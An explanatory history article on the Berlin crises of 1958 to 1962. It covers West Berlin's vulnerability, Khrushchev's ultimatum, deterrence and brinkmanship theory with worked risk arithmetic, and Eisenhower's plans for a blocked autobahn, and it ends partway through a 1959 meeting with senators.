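# The Berlin crises of 1958 to 1962 and the nuclear threats made over West Berlin

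## Why was West Berlin so hard to defend?

In the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, the Soviet Union confronted the United States, Britain and France over West Berlin. The crisis began in November 1958, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the three Western powers six months to give up their position in the city. It lasted through the final years of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency and the first two of John F. Kennedy's, and faded only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. No army fought over Berlin, but the Western troops there could not have held the city, so both presidents let the Soviet government understand that an attempt to push the West out could end in nuclear war.

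### The city and its garrison

In 1958 Germany was divided into two states. The Federal Republic, or West Germany, belonged to NATO, the Western alliance, while the German Democratic Republic (GDR), or East Germany, was a Soviet ally that the Western powers did not recognise. Berlin lay 90 miles inside the GDR, according to Neil Carmichael's *A Brief History of the Berlin Crisis of 1961* (2011). Soviet forces occupied the city's eastern sector, and American, British and French forces occupied the three western sectors, where more than two million people lived. Nearly everything they bought from the West crossed East Germany by road, rail or canal, or flew over it in one of three air corridors from Hamburg, Hanover and Frankfurt.

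In December 1958 the United States told the Soviet Union that the three Western powers had about 10,000 men in Berlin, while the Soviet Union had some 350,000 troops in East Germany and the GDR had more than 200,000. The European history archive CVCE reprints the reply as *Note from the United States to the Soviet Union* (1958). By these figures, the eastern forces outnumbered the Western garrison by about 55 to one. The United States was arguing that so small a garrison threatened nobody, and its eastern figures were estimates, but the garrison would have been heavily outnumbered even if those estimates were far off. NATO's main armies were in West Germany and would have had to fight across 90 miles of East German territory to reach the city.

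According to the Allied Museum's *The Second Berlin Crisis, 1958 to 1962*, the garrison in West Berlin had orders to hold off an attacker in street and house-to-house fighting until the troops' governments had decided how to respond. Strategists call a garrison a tripwire force when it is too small to win but is placed so that an attack on it draws its home country into the war.

An enemy could also threaten West Berlin without attacking it, by cutting off its supplies. In June 1948 Soviet forces halted all road, rail and barge traffic to the western sectors. The sectors had about a month's food and coal, according to the course notes *Three Berlin Crises*, from OLLI at George Mason University. American and British planes then supplied the city, and Soviet forces could have stopped them only by shooting them down. The Soviet government lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

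### Rights without an end date

The Western garrisons were in Berlin as conquerors. On 12 September 1944, American, British and Soviet negotiators signed a protocol that divided Germany into occupation zones and set Berlin apart for joint occupation. France joined in 1945. When Germany surrendered, the Soviet army held Berlin, while Western troops held more than a third of the future Soviet zone. In July 1945 the Americans began to withdraw from that territory and entered Berlin. In 1958 American officials called the western sectors the quid pro quo for that withdrawal, arguing that the Soviet Union could hardly keep Saxony and Thuringia and cancel the other half of the exchange.

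The protocol on zones had no end date because its signatories expected the occupation to end with a German peace treaty and did not know how long that would take. In a legal statement of 20 December 1958, the State Department pointed out that a separate agreement on the machinery of joint control covered only an "initial period" after the surrender, but that the protocol had no such clause and the occupation "might be many years" in finishing its work (reprinted as German History in Documents and Images' *U.S. State Department Memorandum*, 1958). The wartime allies then disagreed about which Germans should sign the treaty. The Western powers wanted free elections across Germany first, while the Soviet government wanted its East German partners to have an equal voice, and the city's temporary arrangements became permanent.

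Access was the weaker part of the Western claim. As the CIA's documentary history *When I go to sleep at night* points out, no formal agreement guaranteed continuous access by land until 1972. The West had a written four-power agreement of November 1945 on the air corridors, working arrangements from the same year for particular roads and rail lines, and a Soviet undertaking of June 1949 to keep transport functioning normally. American lawyers inferred the missing right. Philip Jessup, in *Rights of the United States in Berlin*, had told the UN Security Council in October 1948 that free access was "implicit" in the four-power agreements, and in a statement ten years later the State Department called it an "essential corollary" of the right of occupation. The argument is respectable, since an army cannot occupy a place it cannot reach, but it left the daily details, such as who could inspect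 whose papers, to habit.

### The way out through Berlin

Until August 1961 the boundary between Berlin's Soviet and western sectors was open. An East German who wanted to leave for good could cross the city, register at the Marienfelde reception centre in West Berlin and fly on to West Germany, avoiding the GDR's border police. Carmichael estimates that 3.7 to 4 million people had gone west by the time the border closed, from a state with a population of roughly 17 million. At the beginning of August 1961, about 1,500 people were leaving each day.

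The departures hurt the GDR more than the numbers suggest, because the state had trained many of the people who left. The CIA's *Chronology of the Berlin Problem Since the Fall of 1958* (1961) records a steady flight of physicians, dentists and teachers. By the spring of 1959 the GDR was so short of medical staff that it was recruiting replacements from other communist countries, and it had reportedly set up a commission to stop the defections and persuade people to return. Khrushchev's pressure on the city made the problem worse for his ally. Carmichael observes that more East Germans left each time Khrushchev spoke about Berlin.

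This explains why the GDR wanted control of the routes for more than prestige. Its leaders had little to gain from stopping American army trucks, but more to gain from controlling civilian planes. On 27 October 1958, two weeks before Khrushchev opened the crisis, the East German party leader, Walter Ulbricht, claimed the right to control all non-military flights in the corridors.

### The speech and the note

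Khrushchev opened the crisis on 10 November 1958 with a speech to 15,000 people at a Soviet-Polish friendship rally in Moscow's Sports Palace. He read slowly from a prepared text, which Time's *Pressure at Berlin* took as a sign that he wanted a serious hearing. In the speech, published as *Address given by Nikita Khrushchev on the GDR and Berlin* (Khrushchev, 1958), he said the Western powers had broken the Potsdam Agreement of August 1945 by rearming West Germany, and so had destroyed the legal basis for their presence in Berlin. He said the Soviet Union would hand its remaining functions in the city to the GDR, and the Western powers could settle any business there with the East Germans. He warned that an attack on the GDR would count as an attack on the Soviet Union. That same day, State Department spokesman Lincoln White repeated that the three powers would fight if necessary for West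 Berlin's freedom, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

The formal note followed on 27 November (full text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Berlin Ultimatum*, 1958). In it the Soviet government declared the 1944 protocol "null and void" and proposed making West Berlin a demilitarised "free city" with its own government. The city could keep its capitalist economy, and the United Nations might help to guarantee its status. The Soviet authorities would not interfere with Western military traffic for six months. If there was no agreement by then, they would carry out the change through an agreement with the GDR, which would then exercise its sovereignty "on land, on water, and in the air". Soviet officers would also end all contact with their Western counterparts on Berlin matters. The proposal did not apply to East Berlin, which was to stay the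 capital of the GDR.

Khrushchev had the weaker legal case. The protocol had come into force six months before Potsdam and did not depend on it. By the CIA's account, he admitted at a press conference on 19 March 1959 that the Western powers had a "lawful right" to be in Berlin. His fallback argument was that a separate peace treaty between the Soviet Union and the GDR would end that right. He first said publicly that he was ready to sign one in February 1959, and he held that threat in reserve for years after his original six-month deadline had passed.

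### A rubber stamp

If the Soviet government had done what it announced when the six months ended, an East German would have replaced the Soviet officer who checked drivers' papers at the autobahn checkpoint. When a convoy of American trucks arrived, he would have asked for the same papers, stamped them and waved the trucks through.

If an American in a convoy to West Berlin handed his papers to an East German official, the road would stay open without any fighting. But he would have accepted that a state his government did not recognise could decide who travelled to the city, and a month later the same official might demand a visa or a look inside the trucks. If the American refused, the convoy would stop because of an American decision. To get it moving again, Western soldiers would have to push through a barrier, and perhaps fire first, in a dispute over paperwork.

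Within days, the US mission in West Berlin saw the problem. It warned in a secret cable of 20 November that the handover would be a trap to secure recognition of the GDR (listed in the catalogue of the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Crisis, 1958-1962*). Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to avoid this with a legal fiction. At a press conference on 26 November, he said the West might deal with East German officials as "agents" of the Soviet Union, so that the Soviet government would remain responsible for access (Dulles 1958, *John Foster Dulles on the Possibility of Negotiations with the GDR*). About two days later, in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to Senator Hickenlooper*, he explained in confidence that the West already treated GDR officials this way in some respects, and that a secret contingency paper agreed with Britain and France had provided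 for it for several years.

The agent theory required the East Germans to cooperate, or at least to stay silent. When a reporter asked Dulles what would happen if they insisted that they were acting for an independent state, he declined to be more specific. A CIA report on the Western side of the crisis relays a bleaker assessment from a redacted source, that practical dealings with the GDR would lead almost at once to a choice between recognition and a blockade that "could only be broken by force". A second airlift was also unattractive. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned on 14 November of being "saddled with" one indefinitely while the East Germans found other ways to put pressure on the city.

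The problem arose on a small scale on 2 February 1959, when Soviet soldiers at Helmstedt, the crossing point on the West German border, stopped five US Army trucks because the Americans would not let them inspect the cargo. The soldiers held the trucks for 54 hours. By the time they released them, the CIA notes, Western plans to free the trucks by military action were "well advanced", even though the United States fully accepted the presence of Soviet soldiers at the checkpoint.

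### Five terms

Strategists use *deterrence* to mean preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh its gain. White's statement that the West would fight for the city was an example. *Compellence* means using a threat to make another party do something, or stop something it has begun. The Soviet Union attempted this in the November note, which gave the Western powers six months to change their position or face the consequences. The stamp would have reversed these roles. The West only had to deter a change while Soviet officers manned the checkpoint, but with an East German in charge and a convoy waiting at the barrier, it would have had to compel somebody to open the road.

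*Extended deterrence* means deterring an attack on an ally or a distant territory rather than on one's own country. Few people would doubt that the United States would respond to an attack on Washington. In Berlin, it was offering to risk an attack on Washington to protect the people of a city it had bombed as an enemy capital less than fourteen years earlier.

Western threats to defend the city therefore needed *credibility*, the degree to which the other side believes a threat would be carried out. The Soviet note attacked that credibility by saying that "only madmen" would start a world war to preserve the privileges of occupiers. This was propaganda, but it identified the real weakness in the Western position, that a nuclear war was absurdly out of proportion to a dispute over a checkpoint procedure. Western governments answered that the procedure stood for something larger. According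 to the National Security Archive, Washington feared that a failure in Berlin could disrupt NATO and weaken American influence in West Germany.

*Assurance*, convincing an ally that a guarantee to it will be honoured, could conflict with the search for a peaceful way through the checkpoint. Dulles's remark about agents lowered the chance of a fight over a stamp. But *Berliners Doubt Intentions Of The West*, a newspaper report of 11 December 1958 in the archive Papers Past, called the remark "catastrophic" and described West Berliners as appalled and losing their trust in the Western powers. That is one report, not an opinion poll, but the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, also strongly opposed even practical dealings with GDR officials. His foreign policy rested on the claim that his government alone represented all Germans.

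### Outline of events

The dates come mainly from the Allied Museum and the CIA.

- **10 November 1958:** Khrushchev announces that the Soviet Union will hand its functions in Berlin to the GDR.
- **27 November 1958:** The Soviet note sets a six-month deadline and proposes a "free city".
- **31 December 1958:** The three Western powers reject the demands and offer wider talks on Germany.
- **2–4 February 1959:** Soviet soldiers hold five American trucks at Helmstedt.
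- **17 February 1959:** Khrushchev first threatens a separate peace treaty with the GDR.
- **21 February–3 March 1959:** Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, visits Moscow to ease the tension.
- **April 1959:** The Western powers set up Live Oak, a secret staff to plan for a blocked route to Berlin.
- **May–August 1959:** The four foreign ministers meet in Geneva without result, and the deadline passes.
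- **September 1959:** Khrushchev visits Eisenhower at Camp David.
- **May 1960:** Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Khrushchev breaks off the Paris summit.
- **3–4 June 1961:** Kennedy and Khrushchev meet in Vienna, and Khrushchev renews the treaty threat.
- **25 July 1961:** Kennedy commits the United States to West Berlin in a television address.
- **13 August 1961:** The GDR seals the sector boundary and begins to build the Berlin Wall.
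- **27–28 October 1961:** American and Soviet tanks face each other for 16 hours at Checkpoint Charlie.
- **October 1962:** During the Cuban missile crisis Washington expects a Soviet move against West Berlin, and none comes.

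## How can a government credibly threaten a war that would ruin it?

In January 1954 Dulles announced that the United States would answer communist aggression by "means and at places of our own choosing". He appeared to mean nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union or China. *Massive retaliation*, the policy of relying on a large nuclear response to deter even limited attacks, was most credible while Soviet forces had no reliable way to strike American territory. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, dates the end of that period to 1957. After that, *general war*, the official American term for all-out war with the Soviet Union, including the use of nuclear weapons, could destroy the largest American cities. A president who threatened general war over Berlin would therefore have strong reason not to carry out the threat.

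Khrushchev exploited the difficulty of making such a threat credible. George and Smoke, in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), describe his reasoning as a chain of choices. If East Germany closed the road to Berlin, the Western powers would have to accept the loss or send troops to reopen it. If Soviet forces defeated those troops, the West would have to accept the loss or use nuclear weapons, which would quickly lead to a general war it could not win. If the West was unwilling to use nuclear weapons, it therefore had no reason to send troops.

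Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet nuclear strength, but his argument held even without Soviet superiority, as long as a general war would be so destructive that no president would choose it.

### Two costs to compare

A defender that has threatened war will carry out the threat only if, when the time comes,

cost of yielding > cost of war.

A government loses little by making a threat before a challenge, and the threat may prevent the challenge altogether. Once the challenge comes, the threat has failed to deter, and the defender has to choose among the remaining options. If an enemy has just bombed Washington, the United States has already suffered much of the damage of a war, so retaliation adds less to it. But American cities are still standing if the enemy has only closed a road in East Germany, and nearly all the damage of a war would be still to come.

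The economist Thomas Schelling approached the problem through bargaining. A buyer who says "that is my final offer" has a reason to say so whether or not it is true, so the seller has little reason to believe it. A buyer who made it impossible for himself to pay more would get the lower price. Schelling applied this idea to foreign policy in a 1956 article and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a government can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. Political scientists call this tying one's hands, and *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) describes how widely they adopted the idea. Schelling also advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet "doomsday machine" automatically destroys humanity in response to any nuclear attack. Such a machine would solve the credibility problem completely, but a false alarm would kill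 everyone.

A government also has less drastic ways to make carrying out its threat preferable to yielding. It can make yielding more damaging to itself by staking its reputation or its soldiers on the outcome. It can threaten a risk of war instead of a certain war. Or it can try to reduce the harm it would suffer from fighting, by preparing for smaller fights or by gaining an advantage in nuclear war.

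### How much risk is a city worth?

The threat of a risk is the easiest to explain with numbers. The ones below are imaginary and show only how the arithmetic works.

Suppose the defender would lose 20 units if West Berlin fell, the challenger would gain 10 by taking it, and each would lose 100 in a war. If standing firm meant certain war, the defender would yield, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. But if standing firm brings only a 10% risk of war, and the challenger gives way if war does not come, the defender's expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10. That is less than the certain loss of 20 from yielding, so the defender stands firm. The highest risk it will accept, called its *critical risk*, is 20%, where the two losses are equal.

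The challenger can stop at any time and be no worse off than before. If it presses on at a risk *p*, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of gaining 10 and a chance of *p* of losing 100. It breaks even when

10 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × *p*,

which gives *p* = 10/110, or about 9%. If the shared risk of war climbs slowly from zero, both sides will still accept it at 5%. At 10% the challenger wants to stop, while the defender would go on to 20%. The challenger gives way first, although war would be equally terrible for both.

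With the stakes reversed, the defender loses 10 by yielding and the challenger gains 20 by winning. The defender's limit then falls to 10/100, or 10%, and the challenger's rises to 20/120, or about 17%, so this time the defender gives way first.

So a government that could never credibly threaten to start a war might still credibly threaten to let the risk of war grow, provided it cares more about the outcome than its opponent does. That gives both sides a reason to exaggerate how much they care. If the challenger in the first example believes that the defender would lose only 5 by giving up the city, it will expect the defender to back down at a risk of 5%. It will then keep pressing beyond 5%, expecting to win, while the defender, whose real limit is 20%, also stands firm. The danger of war keeps rising even though each side is acting sensibly on its own estimates.

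### Staking a reputation

A president can make it harder to back down by promising in public to defend the city. If he broke the promise, he might lose votes at home and make other allies doubt American guarantees. The political scientist James Fearon called the political damage a leader suffers for not following through on a threat "audience costs". In Berlin that damage looked serious, because Washington feared for NATO and for its influence in West Germany. According to George and Smoke, Western officials also assumed that withdrawing under pressure might encourage further Soviet demands.

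If such promises raise the loss from yielding from 20 to 40 in the example, the highest risk of war the defender will accept rises from 20% to 40%. This greatly strengthens the defender in a contest of risk, but it doesn't make a deliberate choice of war believable, because a loss of 40 is still far smaller than the loss of 100 from war.

The opponent can use the same method, as Khrushchev did when he staked his reputation on a public deadline. If the challenger would lose 10 in prestige by backing down, its limit in the first example rises from 9% to 20/110, or about 18%, nearly as high as the defender's original 20%. Public promises on both sides can therefore leave the balance of resolve roughly unchanged and make the crisis more dangerous.

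Governments also tend to leave themselves a way out. Reiter argues that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they want their threats believed. He points out that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough to let a signatory stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, lets each member decide what level of help is appropriate. Reiter says governments prefer to "sink costs", meaning they take expensive steps before anyone challenges the commitment. This can show that a government is serious while leaving it free to choose later between war and retreat. It is also disputed whether a reputation for firmness impresses opponents at all.

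### What could 12,000 soldiers do?

A government can abandon a verbal threat more easily than it can abandon its soldiers, which is the argument for a tripwire force. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do in Berlin. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered. He thought their deaths would guarantee that the fighting could not stop there, because the pride and reputation of the United States would be at stake.

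The garrison also had a second function, which did not depend on anyone's desire for revenge. George and Smoke write that Western planners meant the garrison to be just large enough that the Soviet army would need a large and completely unambiguous attack to take the city quickly. Without Western troops, a few thousand East German police might have taken over West Berlin in a night and called it a local uprising.

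The first function has come under heavy criticism. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Reiter and Poast argue that the deaths of a few soldiers do not reliably push a country into a larger war. In October 1941, German submarine attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew its forces. Even an attacker that expects a response may hope for a *fait accompli*, a conquest so quick that the defender would have to fight a long and difficult war to reverse it.

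Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By that September, North Korea estimated that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 and told Kim the war should be "quick and speedy", so that the Americans would not have time to respond. American officials had described the reduced force as a tripwire, but it did not deter the attack.

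The comparison is useful but imperfect. Between Stalin's two answers, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won the civil war in China, and either event could have made him bolder. The United States also did fight for South Korea. Stalin wrongly thought that North Korea could win before American help arrived, so he misjudged speed and strength more than American honour.

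Reiter and Poast also discuss Belgium in 1914, where German generals expected Britain to enter the war but attacked anyway because they thought British troops would arrive too late. They infer that a small British force in Belgium would not have deterred the generals. Britain had no troops there, so the inference is untested.

Reiter and Poast say that Soviet and East German leaders never discussed invading West Berlin, even as a contingency, and conclude that the garrison had no planned attack to deter. The garrison may still have mattered, since leaders may not bother to plan an attack they consider hopelessly dangerous. But the finding weakens Schelling's confident claim that the garrison held off the Red Army. In *Untied Hands*, the 2025 book that develops these arguments, Reiter goes further and denies that the governments involved intended small deployments in Europe, including the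 one in Berlin, as tripwires. George and Smoke's account of the garrison's purpose suggests otherwise, though a force can be meant to make an attack unmistakable without being meant to tie a president's hands.

### Asking the public

Several researchers have tested the tripwire idea by asking Americans about imaginary wars. In a Good Authority article on American troops in South Korea, Ward and Musgrave (2018) report showing 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 details, including how many American troops were in the victim's territory. Participants were only about three percentage points more likely to support intervention when tens of thousands of American troops were present than when there were none. A few thousand troops had about the same effect.

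Other details affected support much more. Support was about 15 points lower when an intervention would probably fail than when it was almost certain to succeed, and about 17 points lower when participants expected more than 10,000 American casualties instead of several hundred. In Berlin, a garrison of 12,000 could do little to improve the chance of success or reduce the expected casualties.

The enemy in those scenarios had not attacked the American troops, so the experiment tested the effect of their presence but not of an attack on them. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) describes two further experiments that tested the effect of an attack. Attacks on American troops abroad increased support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation.

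An article that Vandenbroeck published online in 2025 describes a larger survey by the polling organisation NORC for University of Chicago researchers. NORC asked 2,000 members of the public and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier off the coast of an ally. When the attack killed nobody, 51% supported a counterstrike, compared with 57% when it killed 250 sailors. The margin of error was three points, so the deaths made a small difference at most. In this survey, however, people gave reputation as a reason more often than revenge. That may be because the scenario was different, or because people were reluctant to tell a pollster that they wanted revenge.

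Both sets of results suggest that dead soldiers add something to public support for war, but much less than Schelling implied. It is less clear how far this applies to Berlin, where a president might have had only hours to respond to the destruction of the garrison and no time to wait for a poll. Slantchev, discussing American forces in Europe as a whole, asks whether the United States would answer the loss of 20,000 to 40,000 soldiers with a nuclear strike if that meant losing New York, San Francisco and Boston. He thinks the deaths alone would not have made the risk believable, but the prospect of losing Western Europe might have. Still, the Soviet government did not need to be certain of an American response to be deterred. In the worked example, a 10% chance of general war would have been enough to stop it.

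### Letting the danger grow

Schelling's best-known answer to this problem, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can take steps that might lead to nuclear war without anyone deciding to start one, so it does not have to promise that it would start one itself. If it moves troops up to a blocked road, for example, a frightened officer may open fire, the other side may send reinforcements, and each government may misread the other's preparations. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, where a person can slip without choosing to jump. *Brinkmanship*, in this sense, means pressuring an opponent by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls.

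This gets around the inequality because the defender only has to choose a step that might lead to war, rather than choose the war itself and a certain loss of 100. In the example, it will take that step as long as the risk of war stays below 20%. Both sides face this risk, and the opponent can end it by giving way.

The risk of accidental war puts pressure on an opponent only if it is real, so a government has to loosen control of its forces and may get the war it was trying to avoid. Reiter argues that leaders understand this and never deliberately create such a risk to gain an advantage. On his reading of the record, accidental escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and fear of it has almost never made an opponent give in.

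The peaceful endings in that record are weaker evidence than they look. If twenty crises each carried a 3% risk of war, all twenty would end peacefully about 54% of the time, so a long run of peaceful endings is compatible with risks large enough to matter in Schelling's theory. The 46% chance of at least one war is also an argument against relying on brinkmanship. Reiter's stronger evidence is what leaders wrote and said in private about keeping control. Even so, a leader may worry about a danger that his opponent did not create on purpose. George and Smoke note that Soviet leaders could not dismiss the possibility of an irrational American overreaction to an open move against Berlin, and that this strengthened deterrence.

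### Smaller fights

A more conventional answer is to prepare options between yielding and general war, so that a president always has one he might plausibly choose. Army officers such as General Maxwell Taylor made this case against massive retaliation in the 1950s. They said that without enough conventional forces, the United States would have to accept defeat in a limited war or turn to nuclear weapons. The Eisenhower administration replied with "graduated deterrence", the idea of using a limited number of smaller nuclear weapons against enemy troops in a confined area. Slantchev notes that critics disliked this because it still required the agonising move from conventional to nuclear war. The Kennedy administration later preferred *flexible response*, which meant preparing several levels of force so that nuclear war was not the only alternative to yielding.

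The threat of a smaller fight is easier to believe than the threat of general war. Suppose the defender would lose 5 in a battle on the autobahn, and the battle carried a 10% risk of general war, which adds an expected loss of 10. The total of 15 is less than the 20 the defender would lose by yielding, so the defender might really fight. The 10% risk is also above the challenger's limit of 9%, so the challenger should back down. In this case the smaller fight works because it might become a larger one, which makes Schelling's remedy similar to Taylor's. Schelling put an argument of this kind to the White House in 1961.

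Around Berlin, however, Soviet forces were stronger at every level short of nuclear war, so each intermediate Western step could end in a local defeat and a harder choice, as in Khrushchev's chain. A long series of steps can also weaken the original threat. An opponent that expects three pauses before anyone uses a nuclear weapon may feel safe testing the first two. The pauses help avoid a mistaken war, but they also give the defender several chances to change its mind.

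### A better nuclear war

The remaining remedy is to reduce the damage a general war would do. A *first strike* is a nuclear attack launched before the enemy has used nuclear weapons, usually aimed at its nuclear forces. If a first strike could destroy enough Soviet bombers and missiles to cut the damage to the United States from 100 to 50, the American limit in the example would rise from 20% to 40%. Deliberately choosing war would be reasonable only if the strike brought the damage below 20. A handful of surviving Soviet weapons could keep it well above that, and an American president would also have to count the damage to European allies within easy reach of Soviet forces.

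This advantage is also dangerous in a crisis. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces to a surprise attack has a reason to use them first, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to strike earlier still. Slantchev concludes that both countries were better off if each had forces that could survive an attack and hit back. But if each side can always hit back, neither can win a nuclear war without heavy losses, and a threat to start one over Berlin becomes hard to believe again.

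### One slice at a time

All these remedies depend on the challenge being large enough to be worth a serious risk. A challenger can avoid this by using *salami tactics*, a series of steps each too small to justify war. Schelling gives the example of a child who is told not to go into the water. The child puts only his feet in and says that he is not "in" it. If the parent lets this pass, he goes a little deeper, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

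In the worked example, the challenger could take the city in ten slices, each worth 2 to the defender and 1 to the challenger. The defender would then accept at most a 2% risk of war to stop any one slice. It still cares more than the challenger, whose limit is about 1%, but to use that advantage it would need a response with a risk between 1% and 2%. Few military responses are that safe, and sending an armed convoy through a barrier might carry a risk of 10%. The defender therefore lets the slice go, and after ten such reasonable decisions it has lost the whole city, which was worth 20 to it.

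A defender can try to prevent this by treating a small encroachment as an attempt to take everything. This was fairly easy inside West Berlin. Schelling thought the city was too small for anyone to ignore small encroachments, and a Soviet platoon crossing the sector boundary would have been hard to overlook. The roads to the city were harder to protect this way, because a garrison could not block a demand for a new stamp or an extra form.

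According to George and Smoke, Western officials were fairly confident that the Soviet Union would not miscalculate so badly as to seize West Berlin, and worried more about less clear violations on the access routes. George and Smoke describe the 1958 Soviet note as a way to "design around" American deterrence. It threatened a change on the roads without yet making one, and because it was vague, each Western government had a different idea of how much danger it faced and what it should concede.

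The six-month deadline fitted this approach less well. Schelling argued that compellence needs a deadline, "otherwise tomorrow never comes", whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely until someone crosses the line. A date made Khrushchev's demand urgent, but it also gave the Western powers a single moment to prepare for, and it would embarrass him if it passed without action. He could have avoided that embarrassment by handing over the checkpoints unannounced. The West would then have had to set its own deadline, over East German officials stamping documents.

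## What did Eisenhower threaten, and did he mean it?

Eisenhower had mostly decided how to respond if the road to West Berlin were blocked nearly five years before Khrushchev set his deadline. *Eisenhower and the Berlin Problem, 1953–1954* (Coleman, 2000) traces his thinking to a disagreement in the National Security Council.

### The policy of 1954

Eisenhower inherited a cautious plan from Harry Truman. If the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin again, the United States would protest, start another airlift, and then go to the United Nations. It would send an ultimatum only when the Western position in the city was close to collapse, with limited military force as the last step. Eisenhower thought this was much too slow. In October 1953 he told the National Security Council that a new blockade would amount to a declaration of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had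 advised that a long airlift was no longer possible. Eisenhower also objected to an airlift on political grounds, because the West would look like the aggressor if it did something more drastic after the airlift had failed months later.

In December officials brought Eisenhower a draft that hardly differed from Truman's plan. He rejected it and said that General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany during the first blockade, had been right to want to test that blockade with an armed convoy. He told the officials to assume that any Berlin crisis had to be over within three months.

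NSC 5404/1, which Eisenhower signed in January 1954, set out the American response if the Soviet Union blocked access to Berlin. The United States would issue an ultimatum and send an armed probe along the autobahn, while mobilising for war at home. If war followed, it would send no more troops towards Berlin, which it could not hold, and would go straight to its plans for general war. The Defense Department later set the size of the probe at one motorised rifle platoon with a truck convoy, or a reinforced platoon on a train. A platoon has about 40 soldiers, too few to fight their way through, and the probe was meant to make Soviet soldiers either open fire or let it pass.

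This was Eisenhower's answer to salami tactics. He worried that a gradual squeeze would leave the situation "so fuzzed up" that he could never find the moment to confront the Soviets, so he planned to force a confrontation at the first encroachment. The danger was that a dispute over one convoy could turn into a decision about general war within days.

Coleman argues that Eisenhower treated the policy as a fallback and a starting point, never as a rigid blueprint. Eisenhower nevertheless reaffirmed it almost word for word in February 1958, nine months before the crisis began. Dulles took little interest in its military details because he expected never to need them. As late as March 1959, he told Christian Herter, who was running the State Department while Dulles was ill, that if American resolve stayed credible there was "not one chance in 1000" of the Soviets pushing to the point of war.

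### A pause after the probe

On 29 January 1959, with the deadline four months away, Eisenhower and his advisers agreed on a plan for the crisis. John S. D. Eisenhower, the president's son and an army major, kept the record of several White House meetings that March, and his *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959) for 5 March outlines the plan. It allowed for measures up to a small probe between Helmstedt and Berlin. If the other side stopped the probe by force, the United States would rally world opinion and prepare for general war.

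Under the 1954 policy, mobilisation would have started alongside the probe, and general war was the next step. The January plan put an interval between the failed probe and the war. Eisenhower opened the meeting on 5 March by complaining that nobody had decided how long the interval would last or what the United States would do with it. He doubted that the United Nations could do anything useful once East Germans had stopped a convoy, and he wanted his advisers to think harder about how to make the Soviets the aggressor. He was just as unhappy with a suggested naval blockade in the North Sea, which he said would take a long time to hurt the Soviet Union, while Berlin would quickly shrivel.

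Eisenhower also showed that he cared little about the East German stamps. He said the main reason for the firm American line on them was to support Adenauer, and by March he had heard that even Adenauer was softening. Allen Dulles, the CIA director and the secretary of state's brother, thought Khrushchev would most likely tell Ulbricht to take over the checkpoints "but to be nice", and Eisenhower agreed. He therefore had no great wish to fight over the challenge he considered most likely, and his threats applied to a less likely one, an actual closing of the road.

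### Three to four corps

On 5 March Eisenhower, who had commanded the Western allies' invasion of Europe in 1944, told his advisers that forcing the road open would take three to four corps. A corps contains at least two divisions, so he probably meant well over 100,000 men. He explained that an army could not hold a highway without also holding a good deal of land on either side of it. He thought any military action at all would be "nearly a matter of general war".

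General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then went through military steps that might strengthen the American position or impress the Soviets, including making small additions to the army in Europe, moving the Second Fleet into the North Atlantic and sending another air unit to Adana in Turkey. Eisenhower approved such moves in principle for their psychological effect, but insisted that the military attempt nothing the Soviets could detect as "a phony". The idea of sending a whole extra division to Europe shocked him.

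The next morning he met the leaders of Congress. According to John Eisenhower's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959) of the meeting, Senator Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader, accepted that the United States could not win on the ground and kept asking what else it could do. Eisenhower answered that at the height of a crisis the country might have to fight a general war to protect its rights. He expected the Soviets to back down first. He said communist governments had bluffed strongly until the last moment over Korea, Vietnam, Lebanon and the Taiwan Strait, then given way. The important question was whether Americans had "the nerve to push our chips into the pot".

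Eisenhower admitted that standing firm might lead to a miscalculation and so to general war, but he said that was only a possibility, whereas appeasement meant certain defeat. Since war would be the bigger loss, his conclusion depends on two guesses, that the risk of war was small and that losing Berlin would be a disaster for the whole Western alliance. He argued for neither at any length, and nobody in the room challenged him.

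### Senator Fulbright's bridge

Eisenhower met a second group of legislators at five o'clock that afternoon. According to John Eisenhower's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959), the President told them that the armed forces had made atomic weapons part of their normal equipment, so any major use of force would involve them. Senator William Fulbright asked what the United States would do if the East Germans blew up the bridges on the autobahn. Senator Richard Russell suggested sending army engineers to put up a temporary bridge. Fulbright then asked whether the United States would respond with atomic weapons if the East Germans fired rifles at the engineers.

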